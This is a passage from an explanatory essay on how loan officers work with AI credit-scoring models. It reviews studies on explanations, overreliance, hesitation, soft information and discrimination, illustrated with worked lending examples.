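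The recommendation could still be right, because ten weak signs of trouble can add up to a real risk. But the contradiction gives the officer a reason to open the full list. Five of the ten signs are an overdraft, a returned direct debit, a late phone bill, a low balance and a small short-term loan, all from the month when David's employer paid him late, so the model has added 1.3 to his score for a single event. If that event should add only 0.3, his score falls to −2.2 and his risk to 10 per cent, and the bank should lend.

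In the second example, the screen shows that the income on an applicant's payslips lowered her predicted risk while the income in her tax record raised it. Both entries should describe the same earnings, so one of them is probably wrong. The officer compares the documents and finds that someone typed €13,000 instead of €31,000.

An officer can spot either contradiction without a theory of what makes borrowers default. This may explain why reasons helped here but did harm in the FCA trial, where the letter rejecting a high earner over one debt-collection account contained no contradiction. The five late payments wrongly recorded in Elena's file wouldn't produce one either, because false entries that are consistent with each other lead to consistent reasons.

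Contradictory reasons might also mean that the case is close, with some facts favoring the loan and others weighing against it. If so, an officer could use a confidence score to find many of the same files with less reading. A contradiction may also come from the program that produces the explanation rather than from the model. An officer should therefore treat it as a reason to look further. In David's case, the officer had grounds for an override only after finding the five entries from one month.

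According to Lu, evaluators and the algorithm together wrongly rejected fewer applicants without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted. This result is valuable because lenders seldom learn about wrongful rejections. But there may still have been some extra defaults, and their number matters. At Elena's bank, one additional bad loan cancels the benefit of four good loans that would otherwise have been rejected.

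### More to read, and a guide to reading it

A second field experiment suggests that the benefit of explanations depends on how much other information the officer has. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang (2025) ran a two-stage experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information evaluators had about applicants, whether the evaluators worked with the model, and whether they saw its explanations.

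When evaluators had both a large volume of information and explanations, the default rate was significantly lower than when the machine made the decisions alone. Evaluators who had only one of the two did not improve on the machine.

*1 + 1 > 2?* reports a lower default rate, more accurate predictions and smaller gaps between men and women. A lender can always reduce defaults by turning more people away, but stricter lending alone does not explain the other gains as easily. The paper attributes the gains to "active rethinking", in which evaluators connected facts they had newly noticed with others that had been overlooked. Some of these connections could correct the machine's mistakes.

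Elena's file shows how this might work. Her officer learns from the explanation that late payments added 0.5 to her score. If the file holds only the application form, the officer can't investigate this further. If it also holds a year of bank statements, the officer can look up the month of the late payments and see that both fell between her last salary from one employer and her first from the next. Without the explanation, the officer would have no particular reason to read those few entries among hundreds.

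Most laboratory loan experiments gave people files with six to eleven facts, nearly all of which the model had used. An explanation could therefore only point people to facts already on the screen. This could be one reason why explanations had so little effect in the laboratory, although the microloan evaluators also differed from laboratory participants in their experience and what they stood to gain.

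The two field experiments are not fully independent. Zhang and Lu worked on both, and both experiments varied the amount of information and whether explanations were given. A test by other researchers, at a lender in another market, would add more evidence than a third experiment of the same kind.

### What suppliers know about their customers

Other studies tested whether people who are free to depart from a model's advice do better than the model. These studies did not vary explanations.

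*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studies trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. The suppliers in the study subscribed to Credit2B, a credit information company. Costello serves on its advisory board. Credit2B's neural network predicts whether each customer will pay on time, and the company uses that prediction to recommend a credit limit.

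Suppliers could not easily ignore that limit, because most of them used Credit2B's report to document their approvals. The researchers designed a slider that let a supplier raise or lower the limit based on "your expertise and private information". Moving the slider also changed the figure in the report, so suppliers could use their own judgement and still have a report that supported their decision. On 30 November 2018, Credit2B released the slider to a randomly chosen half of 428 suppliers, which together had nearly 500,000 customers. Costello and colleagues then compared how the two groups' lending changed up to February 2019.

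Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18 per cent more than other suppliers did. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, but did not lend more in total. They also shifted credit away from the customers with the safest scores.

Payment defaults fell by 13 per cent more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it, even though the suppliers with the slider lent to customers with lower scores. Fewer of their debts went to collection agencies, and their customers' average score from Experian, a separate credit bureau, rose by two to three points more on a scale of 100. The suppliers had apparently found customers whom the model underrated.

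Nearly all of the improvement came from private firms with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The slider made no detectable difference to payment for listed companies or for private firms that used social media. One interpretation is that the model already captured most of what suppliers knew about these firms, so suppliers could add something only when public information was lacking. Suppliers were also more likely to have written comments about the customers whose limits they changed most, which is consistent with their using private knowledge.

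The slider made payment worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for. But orders grew by 68 per cent more at suppliers with the slider, a figure that relies largely on customers' own projections. Some suppliers may have knowingly accepted a greater risk of late payment to win business. The model was trained only to predict payment, so an override that looks like a mistake when judged on payment alone may have served the supplier's wider aims.

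These results cover only the two months after the change, and "default" here means a payment up to 30 days late, which is far milder than never repaying. Credit2B did not record how users moved the slider, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts lent. They did not register the comparisons between customer types in advance, though the comparisons followed established theories about where private knowledge should matter.

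### Half an hour with a loan officer

Researchers call this kind of knowledge soft information. It comes from conversations, relationships and local context, and is hard to record on a form. It is the main type of outside information in lending. The most detailed record of how officers use it comes from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company relied on loan officers until 2020, let a model decide alone from 2021 and brought officers back in mid-2023. The company brought them back partly because a new 24 per cent cap on interest rates limited how far the model could offset high risk by charging more. The model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then randomly assigns each application to an officer, who meets the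 applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended rejecting 61 per cent of them. The company failed to recover its money on very few of them, which at first suggests that officers corrected thousands of mistaken rejections.

But the company collects debts forcefully. It may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy. A borrower can therefore eventually repay even if the model correctly predicted a high risk of trouble. The company also keeps no data on rejected applicants, so nobody can count the mistaken rejections that officers did not correct.

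Chen and colleagues measured profit instead. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan on the terms the officer set, and would have earned an estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the model. The officers' changes reduced the estimated profit on 43 per cent of loans, and their worst decisions lost much more than their best ones gained.

The estimate depends on the strong assumption that default was equally likely whether the company followed the officer or the model. For loans that the model would have rejected, the researchers assumed that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether officers chose the right borrowers. Most of the difference came from loan size, as the officers' credit lines were on average 27 per cent larger than the model's. The calculation also leaves out the cost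 of the officers' time, which could offset much of the gain of about 1,000 yuan per loan.

The study is more informative about when officers do better or worse. The table shows how their contribution to profit differed between loans with each feature and loans without it. The last column, calculated from the published effects, is in percentage points of the amount lent, so +0.46 means an extra 460 yuan for every 100,000 lent.

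| Feature of the loan | Share of loans (%) | Change in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote long comments | 25 | +0.37 |
| Comments discuss the prospects of the business | 14 | +0.22 |
| Comments mention support from family | 13 | +0.46 |
| Comments explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15 | +0.44 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34 | +0.22 |
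| Officer and borrower share a home town | 5 | −1.00 |
| Customer representative works in a remote area | 13 | −0.60 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in number of approvals | 41 | −0.70 |
| Borrower also has loans from other lenders | 38 | −1.47 |
| Officer asked for information the model already had | 18 | −0.48 |
| Officer decided at a peak hour | 26 | −0.23 |
| Officer decided around a public holiday | 5 | −0.38 |

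The first five rows concern soft information. One officer commented that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation, which was now finished. A model's data can include the rising debts, but without the officer's conversation with the borrower, the end of the renovation would be missing, as Elena's new contract was. The effects are small, however, and the comments may not be the cause of the higher profit, because officers may write more about borrowers they already believe in.

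The next three rows reflect agency problems, in which the officer's interests differ from the company's. The result for home towns is fairly strong evidence of favouritism, because officers did not choose which applications they received. The harm outweighed any benefit from what an officer knew about a borrower through sharing a home town. Officers who were behind on approvals could see their colleagues' progress on a large screen in the meeting room.

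Chen and colleagues interpret the next two rows as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it would improve the decision. One officer told them that after more than ten years in the job "we have better judgement than the model". The largest loss in the table comes from borrowers with several lenders, where the company's model should have an advantage because it can process many records at once. Algorithm aversion is a plausible explanation, but the study did not measure officers' attitudes loan by loan. An officer who asks to see a financial statement again may distrust the model, or may have noticed something odd about the applicant.

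The last two rows suggest fatigue. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* provides evidence that soft information loses its value when officers are overloaded. *Making Sense of Soft Information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) found similar evidence at a large American credit union, where using soft information led to worse loans when officers were busy.

On 1 July 2024 the company began to judge officers by the default rate of their recent loans as well as by the number they approved, giving the two equal weight. Officers' comments about business prospects and family support then became more valuable, and the losses from home-town ties and remote areas shrank. But the losses associated with algorithm aversion, fatigue and lagging behind colleagues grew. With more reason to care about quality, officers apparently did more of their own work on each loan, including work the model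 did better. The change applied to everyone at once, so something else that happened in the second half of the year could have contributed to these shifts.

### Advice that customers are willing to follow

A person working with a model may be useful for reasons other than catching its errors. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large European savings bank to compare investment advice from an AI alone with advice from an AI and a human banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not lower the quality of the advice, and it made customers more likely to follow it, especially on riskier decisions. Customers ended up better off as a result.

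The customers gained because the advice was good, but a banker's approval could also make bad advice more persuasive. The experiment provides no evidence that bankers corrected many of the AI's mistakes. In lending, the closest equivalent would be an applicant who accepts a rejection more readily because a person signed it.

### Do professionals correct a discriminatory recommendation?

An override can be judged by its effect on applicants' rights as well as on profit and repayment. Under a law that requires human oversight, the overseer is expected to protect those rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals do this. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited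 1,411 people in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources.

The researchers lent real money, 100 units worth €4.30, to each of 528 members of the public. The money grew to 300 units, and each borrower chose how much of it to return. On average, they returned 108 units. For the hiring version, the same people added up numbers for five minutes.

Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire. The screen showed each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Each banker earned the amount that one of their chosen borrowers had repaid, so they had a reason to choose well.

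The researchers assigned 460 professionals to decide alone. Another 474 had help from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 had help from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The screen showed the AI's grade for each fact next to its overall grade. The researchers warned participants with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

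The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, but they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. This slight influence was still enough to change which gender they favoured. They favoured women when deciding alone, showed no preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

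Participants probably noticed the AI's use of gender, because they had a warning and could see the grade the AI gave to gender in every pair. The warning did not prevent the discrimination. It may have reduced it somewhat, but there is no way to tell, because no group used the generic AI without a warning.

Money may be part of the reason, since most participants would have earned more by always following whichever AI they had. The generic AI was also more accurate than the fair one, at 92 per cent against 85 for loans. In later interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

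Overseers can also add their own biases. German participants preferred German applicants and Italian participants preferred Italians, and such preferences affected their choices as much with an AI as without one. So a German loan officer could correct an AI's bias against women but leave its bias against foreigners in place.

The six facts and the repayment game are very different from a bank's files, but a hiring experiment found a similar effect. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that when people chose whom to interview from equally qualified candidates whose names and affiliations signalled their race, their choices mirrored the bias in simulated AI suggestions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns more generally that merely including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful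 outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

### Why one file rarely reveals unfairness

An applicant's file can contain evidence that the model's recommendation is inaccurate, such as a late payment that belongs to someone else. But a loan officer can't tell from one file whether the model is unfair, because unfairness is a difference in how it treats different people.

Suppose a bank's male and female applicants carry the same risks, but its model approves 70 of every 100 men and 60 of every 100 women. Of the 40 women it rejects, 10 lose a loan because of their gender, and 30 would have been rejected as men too. All 40 files contain something unfavourable, perhaps a late payment or high card use, so an officer who reads them one at a time can't tell which 10 were rejected because of gender.

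An officer who reviewed six men and six women would expect the model to approve about four of each. Someone would need to compare about 350 men with 350 women to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap with a standard statistical test. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had an easier task because they saw applicants side by side with a visible grade for gender, but they still did not correct the bias.

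Repayment records don't help much either, because the ten women never receive a loan to repay. A recommendation can also be both accurate and unfair. If women at some bank did default slightly more often than men, a model that counted gender against every woman might predict better overall, and an officer checking it against past defaults would find nothing to correct.

If the model uses gender directly, the bank can have a computer rerun every application with the gender changed, which an officer cannot do, and flag those for which the recommendation changes. In the example, this check would flag the ten women. If the model uses a stand-in for gender, such as the university in Goyal and colleagues' experiment, changing the gender does not change the recommendation, so the bank has to compare men's and women's approval rates among large numbers of similar applicants.

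Officers may still reduce unfairness without identifying it. The gender gaps in Lu and Zhang's experiment narrowed when evaluators rethought individual cases. If a model's mistakes fall more heavily on one group, correcting mistakes of any kind will help that group most. But officers' overrides can also widen a gap, so Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations regularly monitor AI-assisted decisions for bias. The Joint Research Centre's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), adds that decision-makers should see data on their own performance and possible biases. For example, a bank could show each officer how often they upheld the model's rejections of men and of women with similar files.

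## Why do the same aids produce overreliance in one case and hesitation in another?

Explanations helped factory workers overrule an AI that had misjudged a circuit board. In an online loan experiment, explanations led people to abandon their own correct answers more often. After people practised finding mistakes an AI had made when judging hotel reviews, they accepted less of its good advice.

Researchers have several accounts of why results differ so much, based on whether people can check the model's answer, how much they trust the model and feel responsible for the decision, whether they read the explanation at all, and what it teaches them. More than one account can apply to the same loan, but each leads to different advice for lenders.

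### Can the person check the answer?

According to the verification account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the model's answer take less effort than doing the task again. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) discuss two earlier versions of this idea in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. Fok and Weld argued in 2023 that explanations improve reliance only when they let people verify that the AI is correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, and tested the idea with mazes.

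Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 50 of a bank's rejections is due to a false entry, and that each of these costs the bank €1,500 in lost earnings. Finding these entries is then worth up to €30 per rejected file. Rechecking a whole file takes an officer an hour and costs €40, so the bank would lose money by requiring it. If the explanation cites two late payments, the officer can compare them with a bank statement in five minutes, which costs about €3. But if the officer has no bank statement, the explanation doesn't make checking cheaper, and accepting the recommendation is easiest.

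Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations that made the AI's answer easy to check reduced overreliance in harder mazes. A complex maze takes more effort than a simple one, but it still has a single clear solution.

Zhang and colleagues studied decisions that are hard because several answers look plausible. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose each person's profession from a list of five, including physician and surgeon. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and 97 participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most. The analysis used 14 biographies that the AI got wrong.

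The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. A score of 0 means everyone chose the same profession, and a score of 1 means people were effectively guessing. About 92 per cent of people gave the same answer on the easiest biography, which scored 0.1, compared with 47 per cent on the hardest, which scored 0.66.

People followed wrong predictions much more often as the biographies became harder. For easy biographies, explanations reduced this overreliance, but the benefit shrank as difficulty rose (p = .039). For the easiest biography, the odds of following a wrong prediction were about 2.4 times as high without an explanation as with one, based on the published odds ratios. The benefit disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5, and for the hardest biographies explanations may have slightly increased overreliance.

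The evidence for this pattern is modest, and the corresponding result for accuracy was not significant (p = .118). Even on easy biographies, participants chose the AI's wrong answers more often than they did without its help, and explanations did not significantly reduce that increase.

Lending involves both kinds of difficulty. Finding out from a year of bank statements when a payment was late is like solving a large maze, because it takes effort but has one right answer. Predicting whether an applicant with a 23 per cent risk will repay is more like judging a hard biography. Applied to a yes-or-no decision, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a loan on which 70 per cent of people agree a difficulty of 0.6, which is above the level where explanations stopped helping with biographies. That level may be different for loans, but people's low accuracy on past applications suggests that few loan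 decisions are easy.

The verification account fits the FCA trial, where people could compare a false entry with a true profile, and the microloan experiment, where explanations helped evaluators who had plenty of other information. It explains harm less well, because it implies that an explanation people can't use for checking should leave their decisions unchanged. But in the conversational loan experiment, a dashboard of explanations roughly halved RSR.

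### Trust in the model and responsibility for the decision

That harm might arise because explanations make a model seem more competent. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars had a market value above or below $15,000. Participants answered alone, saw an AI's answer and answered again. About half also saw a SHAP chart. The original model was 98 per cent accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data until it was wrong half the time.

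On average, the AI led participants to correct 0.6 wrong answers and give up one right answer. Afterwards, they rated the clarity of the AI's reasoning, its competence and its responsibility for the outcome. The researchers used these ratings in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through intermediate steps. The table shows the steps that lead to giving up a right answer. A positive coefficient means the two variables tend to rise together.

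| Step | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Seeing explanations → finding the AI transparent | +0.192 |
| Finding the AI transparent → giving up right answers, at equal trust and responsibility | −0.255 |
| Finding the AI transparent → trusting its competence | +0.796 |
| Trusting its competence → giving up right answers | +0.265 |
| Finding the AI transparent → holding it responsible | +0.664 |
| Holding it responsible → giving up right answers | +0.327 |

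Take two participants who trust the AI equally and hold it equally responsible. The one who finds it more transparent tends to give up fewer right answers, which is what designers of explanations hope for. But people who find the AI transparent also tend to trust it more, and people who trust it more give up more right answers. Multiplying those two steps gives 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211. The path through responsibility gives 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217. The overall association is therefore:

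−0.255 + 0.211 + 0.217 = 0.173

The benefit is real in this model, but the two harmful paths outweigh it.

A mediation analysis cannot prove that trust and responsibility caused the harm, because Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations but only measured trust and responsibility. Someone who knows little about cars, for example, might both trust the AI and follow it, even if the trust didn't cause them to follow it. Participants also gave their ratings after the 12 decisions, so people who had often followed the AI may have rated it as competent to justify doing so. Transparency appears protective only after adjusting for trust and responsibility, which are closely correlated with it. Without that adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent gave up slightly more right answers.

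The randomised part of the experiment shows much less. The correlation between seeing explanations and giving up right answers was 0.105, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200.

Testing the role of responsibility requires changing it directly. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes an experiment that came close to doing this. Managers had 20 minutes to review five documents with built-in errors. The researchers told one group that the documents came from an AI tool, another that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and a third that they came from a human employee called Alex. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that the more than 1,200 managers found 18 per cent fewer errors when the AI was called an "employee". The share of accountability they assigned to individuals fell by 9 percentage points,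 and the AI's share rose by 8.

This is better evidence that a shift in responsibility can make people check the AI less carefully, although the label may also have made the AI seem more capable. It doesn't show that explanations cause such a shift. Trust doesn't explain every case of overreliance either. In the conversational loan experiment, the people who used the agent followed the most wrong predictions but didn't report the most trust.

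### Do people read the explanation, and do they want to?

People can't use an explanation they haven't read to check an answer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. They hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the explanations, and 87 per cent of the participants who passed an ordinary attention check missed it.

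These people were not neglecting the task. The 283 participants in the analysis were right 66 per cent of the time alone and 72 per cent of the time with the AI, and those who made their final decision within two seconds did no worse than those who took longer. The hidden instruction was in the easiest of the 15 cases, where the AI agreed with the answer everyone had already chosen. People generally spent about half as long on the AI's answer when it matched their own.

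An officer who reads explanations only after disagreeing with the model will miss errors that both of them make. Suppose Elena's two late payments make her officer lean towards rejection before the recommendation appears. The model also recommends rejection, so the officer moves on without reading the explanation. It lists the late payments, which might have prompted the officer to call Elena.

Disagreeing with the AI made participants in Spillner and colleagues' study spend longer on its answer, but they still judged it poorly. They switched to the AI's answer 48 per cent of the time when it was right and 34 per cent when it was wrong, giving a RAIR of 0.48 and an RSR of 0.66. Written explanations were especially persuasive to people with no experience of AI, who switched 77 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 73 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 51 and 37 per cent for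 those with experience.

The written explanations came in a second round of the study, which used a different AI from the round without explanations. Comparisons between the rounds are unreliable for that reason, but the small gap between 77 and 73 per cent is within one group.

People may also avoid reading an explanation because they would rather not know what is in it. Chan's loan experiment gave 2,512 participants pairs of requests for $10,000 from unemployed applicants (Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*). The AI estimated one applicant's risk of default at below 10 per cent and the other's at above 90 per cent. About 80 per cent of participants chose to see the predictions when they had the option, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*.

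Chan paid some participants a fixed bonus of $0.50 and offered others $1 if the borrower repaid. In a version of the study that drew attention to possible unfairness, participants whose bonus depended on repayment were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than those with a fixed bonus. The difference almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced race and gender. It should have remained if participants had simply wanted to save time.

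In a second experiment, an AI had rated a loan as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the applicant's employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then found out for free that the applicant had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the high rating, they could now discount that rating. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 26 per cent. It rose only when Chan guided them through the reasoning, in which case it increased by 24 per cent.

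An officer who has just learned about Elena's new job could make the same mistake and leave the explanation unopened.

### What does an explanation teach people to believe?

People who read an explanation carefully can still end up with a worse understanding of what makes borrowers repay. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied this in *Expl(AI)ned* with a game modelled on lending. Each of 607 participants had ten units of money to keep or invest with a borrower. Investors ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise, so investing was profitable on average when the chance of repayment was above 50 per cent.

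Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, including competitiveness, patience and agreeableness. They made ten decisions alone and 20 with an AI's prediction, then judged the first ten borrowers again without help. During the 20 assisted decisions, one group also saw how much each trait had contributed to the prediction.

People who saw explanations made the more profitable choice 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 63.1 per cent for people who saw only the prediction. They did worse because they hesitated to invest. The explanations showed that high competitiveness counted against a borrower. When the AI still predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, people with explanations refused to invest 47 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for people without them. People with explanations made the right choice in 54 per cent of these cases, and people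 without them in 79 per cent.

The participants who saw explanations seem to have counted competitiveness twice, since the AI's prediction already took it into account. A loan officer could make the same mistake with late payments. Suppose the model adds 0.5 to an applicant's score for two late payments, puts the risk at 15 per cent and recommends approval. The officer sees "+0.5" on the screen and treats it as a further reason for concern. Adding it again raises the officer's estimate of the risk to almost 23 per cent, and the officer rejects a loan that the bank should make.

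Both groups expected the AI to be right about 71 or 72 per cent of the time, so lower trust does not explain this result. The effect also continued after the explanations were removed. When participants judged the first ten borrowers again without the AI, those who had seen explanations were right 56.5 per cent of the time, compared with 62.7 per cent for the others.

What people kept from the explanations depended on their prior beliefs. After the explanations were removed, people kept giving extra weight to competitiveness and patience, where the explanations had confirmed their views. They had also relied heavily on agreeableness, which the explanations showed to be almost irrelevant to the AI's predictions. They relied on it less while the explanations were on the screen but went back to it afterwards.

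Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz found a similar bias among 153 property professionals who estimated apartment prices. An explanation influenced their later beliefs roughly 50 per cent more when it agreed with their earlier view on whether a feature raised or lowered the price. An officer who overestimates the danger of short job tenure could therefore become more certain of that danger after seeing "+0.3" on many files, even if the model gives tenure the correct, smaller weight.

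What an explanation emphasises can also determine whether people follow or reject a recommendation. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl asked people to predict occupations from biographies with an AI's help. People overrode more of the recommendations that matched gender stereotypes when explanations highlighted words associated with gender. When the highlighted words seemed relevant to the job, people relied on the AI in ways that reinforced stereotyped errors. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

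### Where does hesitation come from?

People may doubt a correct prediction because they count the same evidence twice or because they get a false alarm. The false alarm can be a flag or a low confidence score, as in Cau and Spano's loan experiment.

An explanation can also look odd when the AI's prediction is correct. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Under ordinary conditions, people who saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI had a lower RAIR than people who saw no explanations. Haduong and Smith suggest that some highlights made little sense, such as one that marked the word "is" as a sign of a genuine review. A credit model that predicts well from proxies can give an officer equally strange reasons for a correct recommendation.

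Visible errors also reduce trust. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated six job applicants using their CVs and an AI's suitability scores. Three of the scores were accurate, and three were 40 per cent too low. People trusted the AI less when its scores were wrong, and moved their own ratings further away from them. Explanations weakened this useful doubt, keeping people's ratings closer to the wrong scores, but made little difference to how people used the accurate ones.

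Hunsicker and colleagues argue that people lost trust because the wrong scores violated their expectations. They base this on another mediation analysis, in which the order of the steps was partly a matter of judgement. They had planned to use perceived competence as the intermediate step but replaced it with violated expectations while writing the paper.

If expectations do drive the loss of trust, a correct recommendation could also reduce trust. The participants could judge each applicant from a CV. A loan officer who misjudges risk will find an accurate model surprising and may mistake its correct prediction for an error.

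Putting effort into a decision can also make people reluctant to change it. Spillner and colleagues estimate that each doubling of the time people spent on their first answer lowered the likelihood of switching to the AI's answer by 18 per cent. We might have expected the opposite, since people probably take longer when they are unsure.

General scepticism can also lead people to reject good advice. Across all types of explanation, participants with experience of AI gave up fewer right answers than those without it (32 per cent compared with 40), but they also accepted fewer good corrections (47 per cent compared with 51).

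### Can lenders make people think harder?

If people accept wrong predictions because they don't engage with them, one remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes them think before they can accept a prediction. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues compared three cognitive forcing designs with simple explanations. In one design, people had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's answer. Spillner and colleagues report that the forcing designs reduced overreliance more than the explanations did, but that participants liked them less.

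Later experiments suggest that deciding first offers limited protection. Everyone in Matschak and colleagues' experiment and in the conversational loan experiment decided first, but participants in both still switched from right answers to wrong predictions. Spillner and colleagues also ask whether deciding first might increase hesitation, because people seem to become attached to answers they have worked on.

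For a lender with an accurate model, a little extra hesitation can cancel the benefit of a first decision. In the example of 100 loans, the model could correct the officer on 25 and the officer could correct the model on 10. If a first decision raises RSR by 10 percentage points, the officer gets one more loan right, but a 4-point fall in RAIR cancels that gain. At five minutes per file, the extra step would also add 83 hours of work for every 1,000 applications.

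Lenders could instead raise the stakes. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, participants earned a $0.50 bonus for each right answer. On a third of the reviews, they also lost $0.80 for a wrong answer, and on another third, they earned the bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds. The AI was right on half of the reviews.

The threat of losing money made people spend 40 per cent longer on their first answer and 10 per cent longer on the AI's advice, but it brought no consistent benefit. RSR fell by 6 per cent among people without explanations. Among those who read reasons written by ChatGPT, RSR fell by 8 per cent and RAIR by 5 per cent. Among people with highlighted words, RAIR rose and RSR stayed the same. These differences may be due to chance, because the threat did not significantly predict either ratio.

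The time limit lowered accuracy. People took about 20 seconds per review instead of their usual 30, even though the limit allowed 30. One participant admitted simply going along with the AI on the timed reviews. This suggests that a visible countdown or an hourly file target could do harm at a bank even when officers have enough time.

The extra effort may have achieved so little because of the task. People can tell genuine reviews from fake ones only about 55 per cent of the time, and the participants had nothing to check the reviews against. Extra time is more useful to a loan officer who can call the applicant or look at a bank statement.

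Even so, higher stakes can lead officers to use the model and its explanations less well. Chan's participants were more likely to avoid explanations when their pay depended on repayment. At the Chinese small-business lender, officers who became accountable for defaults seem to have redone work that the model did better. Haduong and Smith also cite a survey of managers by Gazit and colleagues, in which the pressure of responsibility led to less appropriate reliance on AI. Feeling responsible may stop officers from deferring to the model, but it may also make them afraid to follow it when it is right.

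### What each account predicts for a loan

The table applies the four accounts to an officer who sees a feature-based explanation next to a recommendation.

| Account | Helps when | Harms when | Makes no difference when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | The officer can compare a listed fact with a document | Checking one fact gives false reassurance about the rest | The applicant is a close case and the officer has nothing to check |
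| Trust and responsibility | The officer examines the reasons and still feels answerable for the decision | Clear reasons make a weak model look competent, or the officer treats the model as the decision-maker | The officer's trust and sense of responsibility stay the same |
| Attention and motive | The officer disagrees with the model and wants to know why | A long explanation persuades an officer who has barely read it | The model confirms what the officer already thinks, or the officer prefers not to look |
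| Changed beliefs | The officer learns a true pattern that they had underrated | The officer counts a fact twice or becomes surer of a mistaken belief | The explanation contradicts a firm belief, to which the officer soon returns |

The verification account has the most support from lending studies, because explanations worked best when people had something to compare them with. The other accounts better explain why an aid that makes checking possible may still fail.

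Suppose Elena's file includes the bank statement that would expose the false late payment. Her officer wanted to approve the loan and is surprised by the model's rejection, so they read the explanation, open the statement and find another customer's name. All four accounts predict that the explanation will help in this case. If the officer was already inclined to reject her, the explanation will probably make no difference, because no disagreement with the model prompts them to check the statement. If the file doesn't include the statement, an officer who wanted to approve the loan might find the listed late payments convincing and wrongly reject it.

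A wrong approval could be harder to catch. Suppose someone has typed an applicant's income as €31,000 instead of €13,000. The officer could find the error in a minute by checking the payslip in the file. But the officer is behind on the month's approvals, the model recommends lending, and the explanation lists a healthy income as the main reason. The officer has no disagreement with the model to prompt a check, and finding the error would mean one approval fewer. A lender could overcome this by requiring officers to check the income against the payslip on every large loan, whatever the model recommends.
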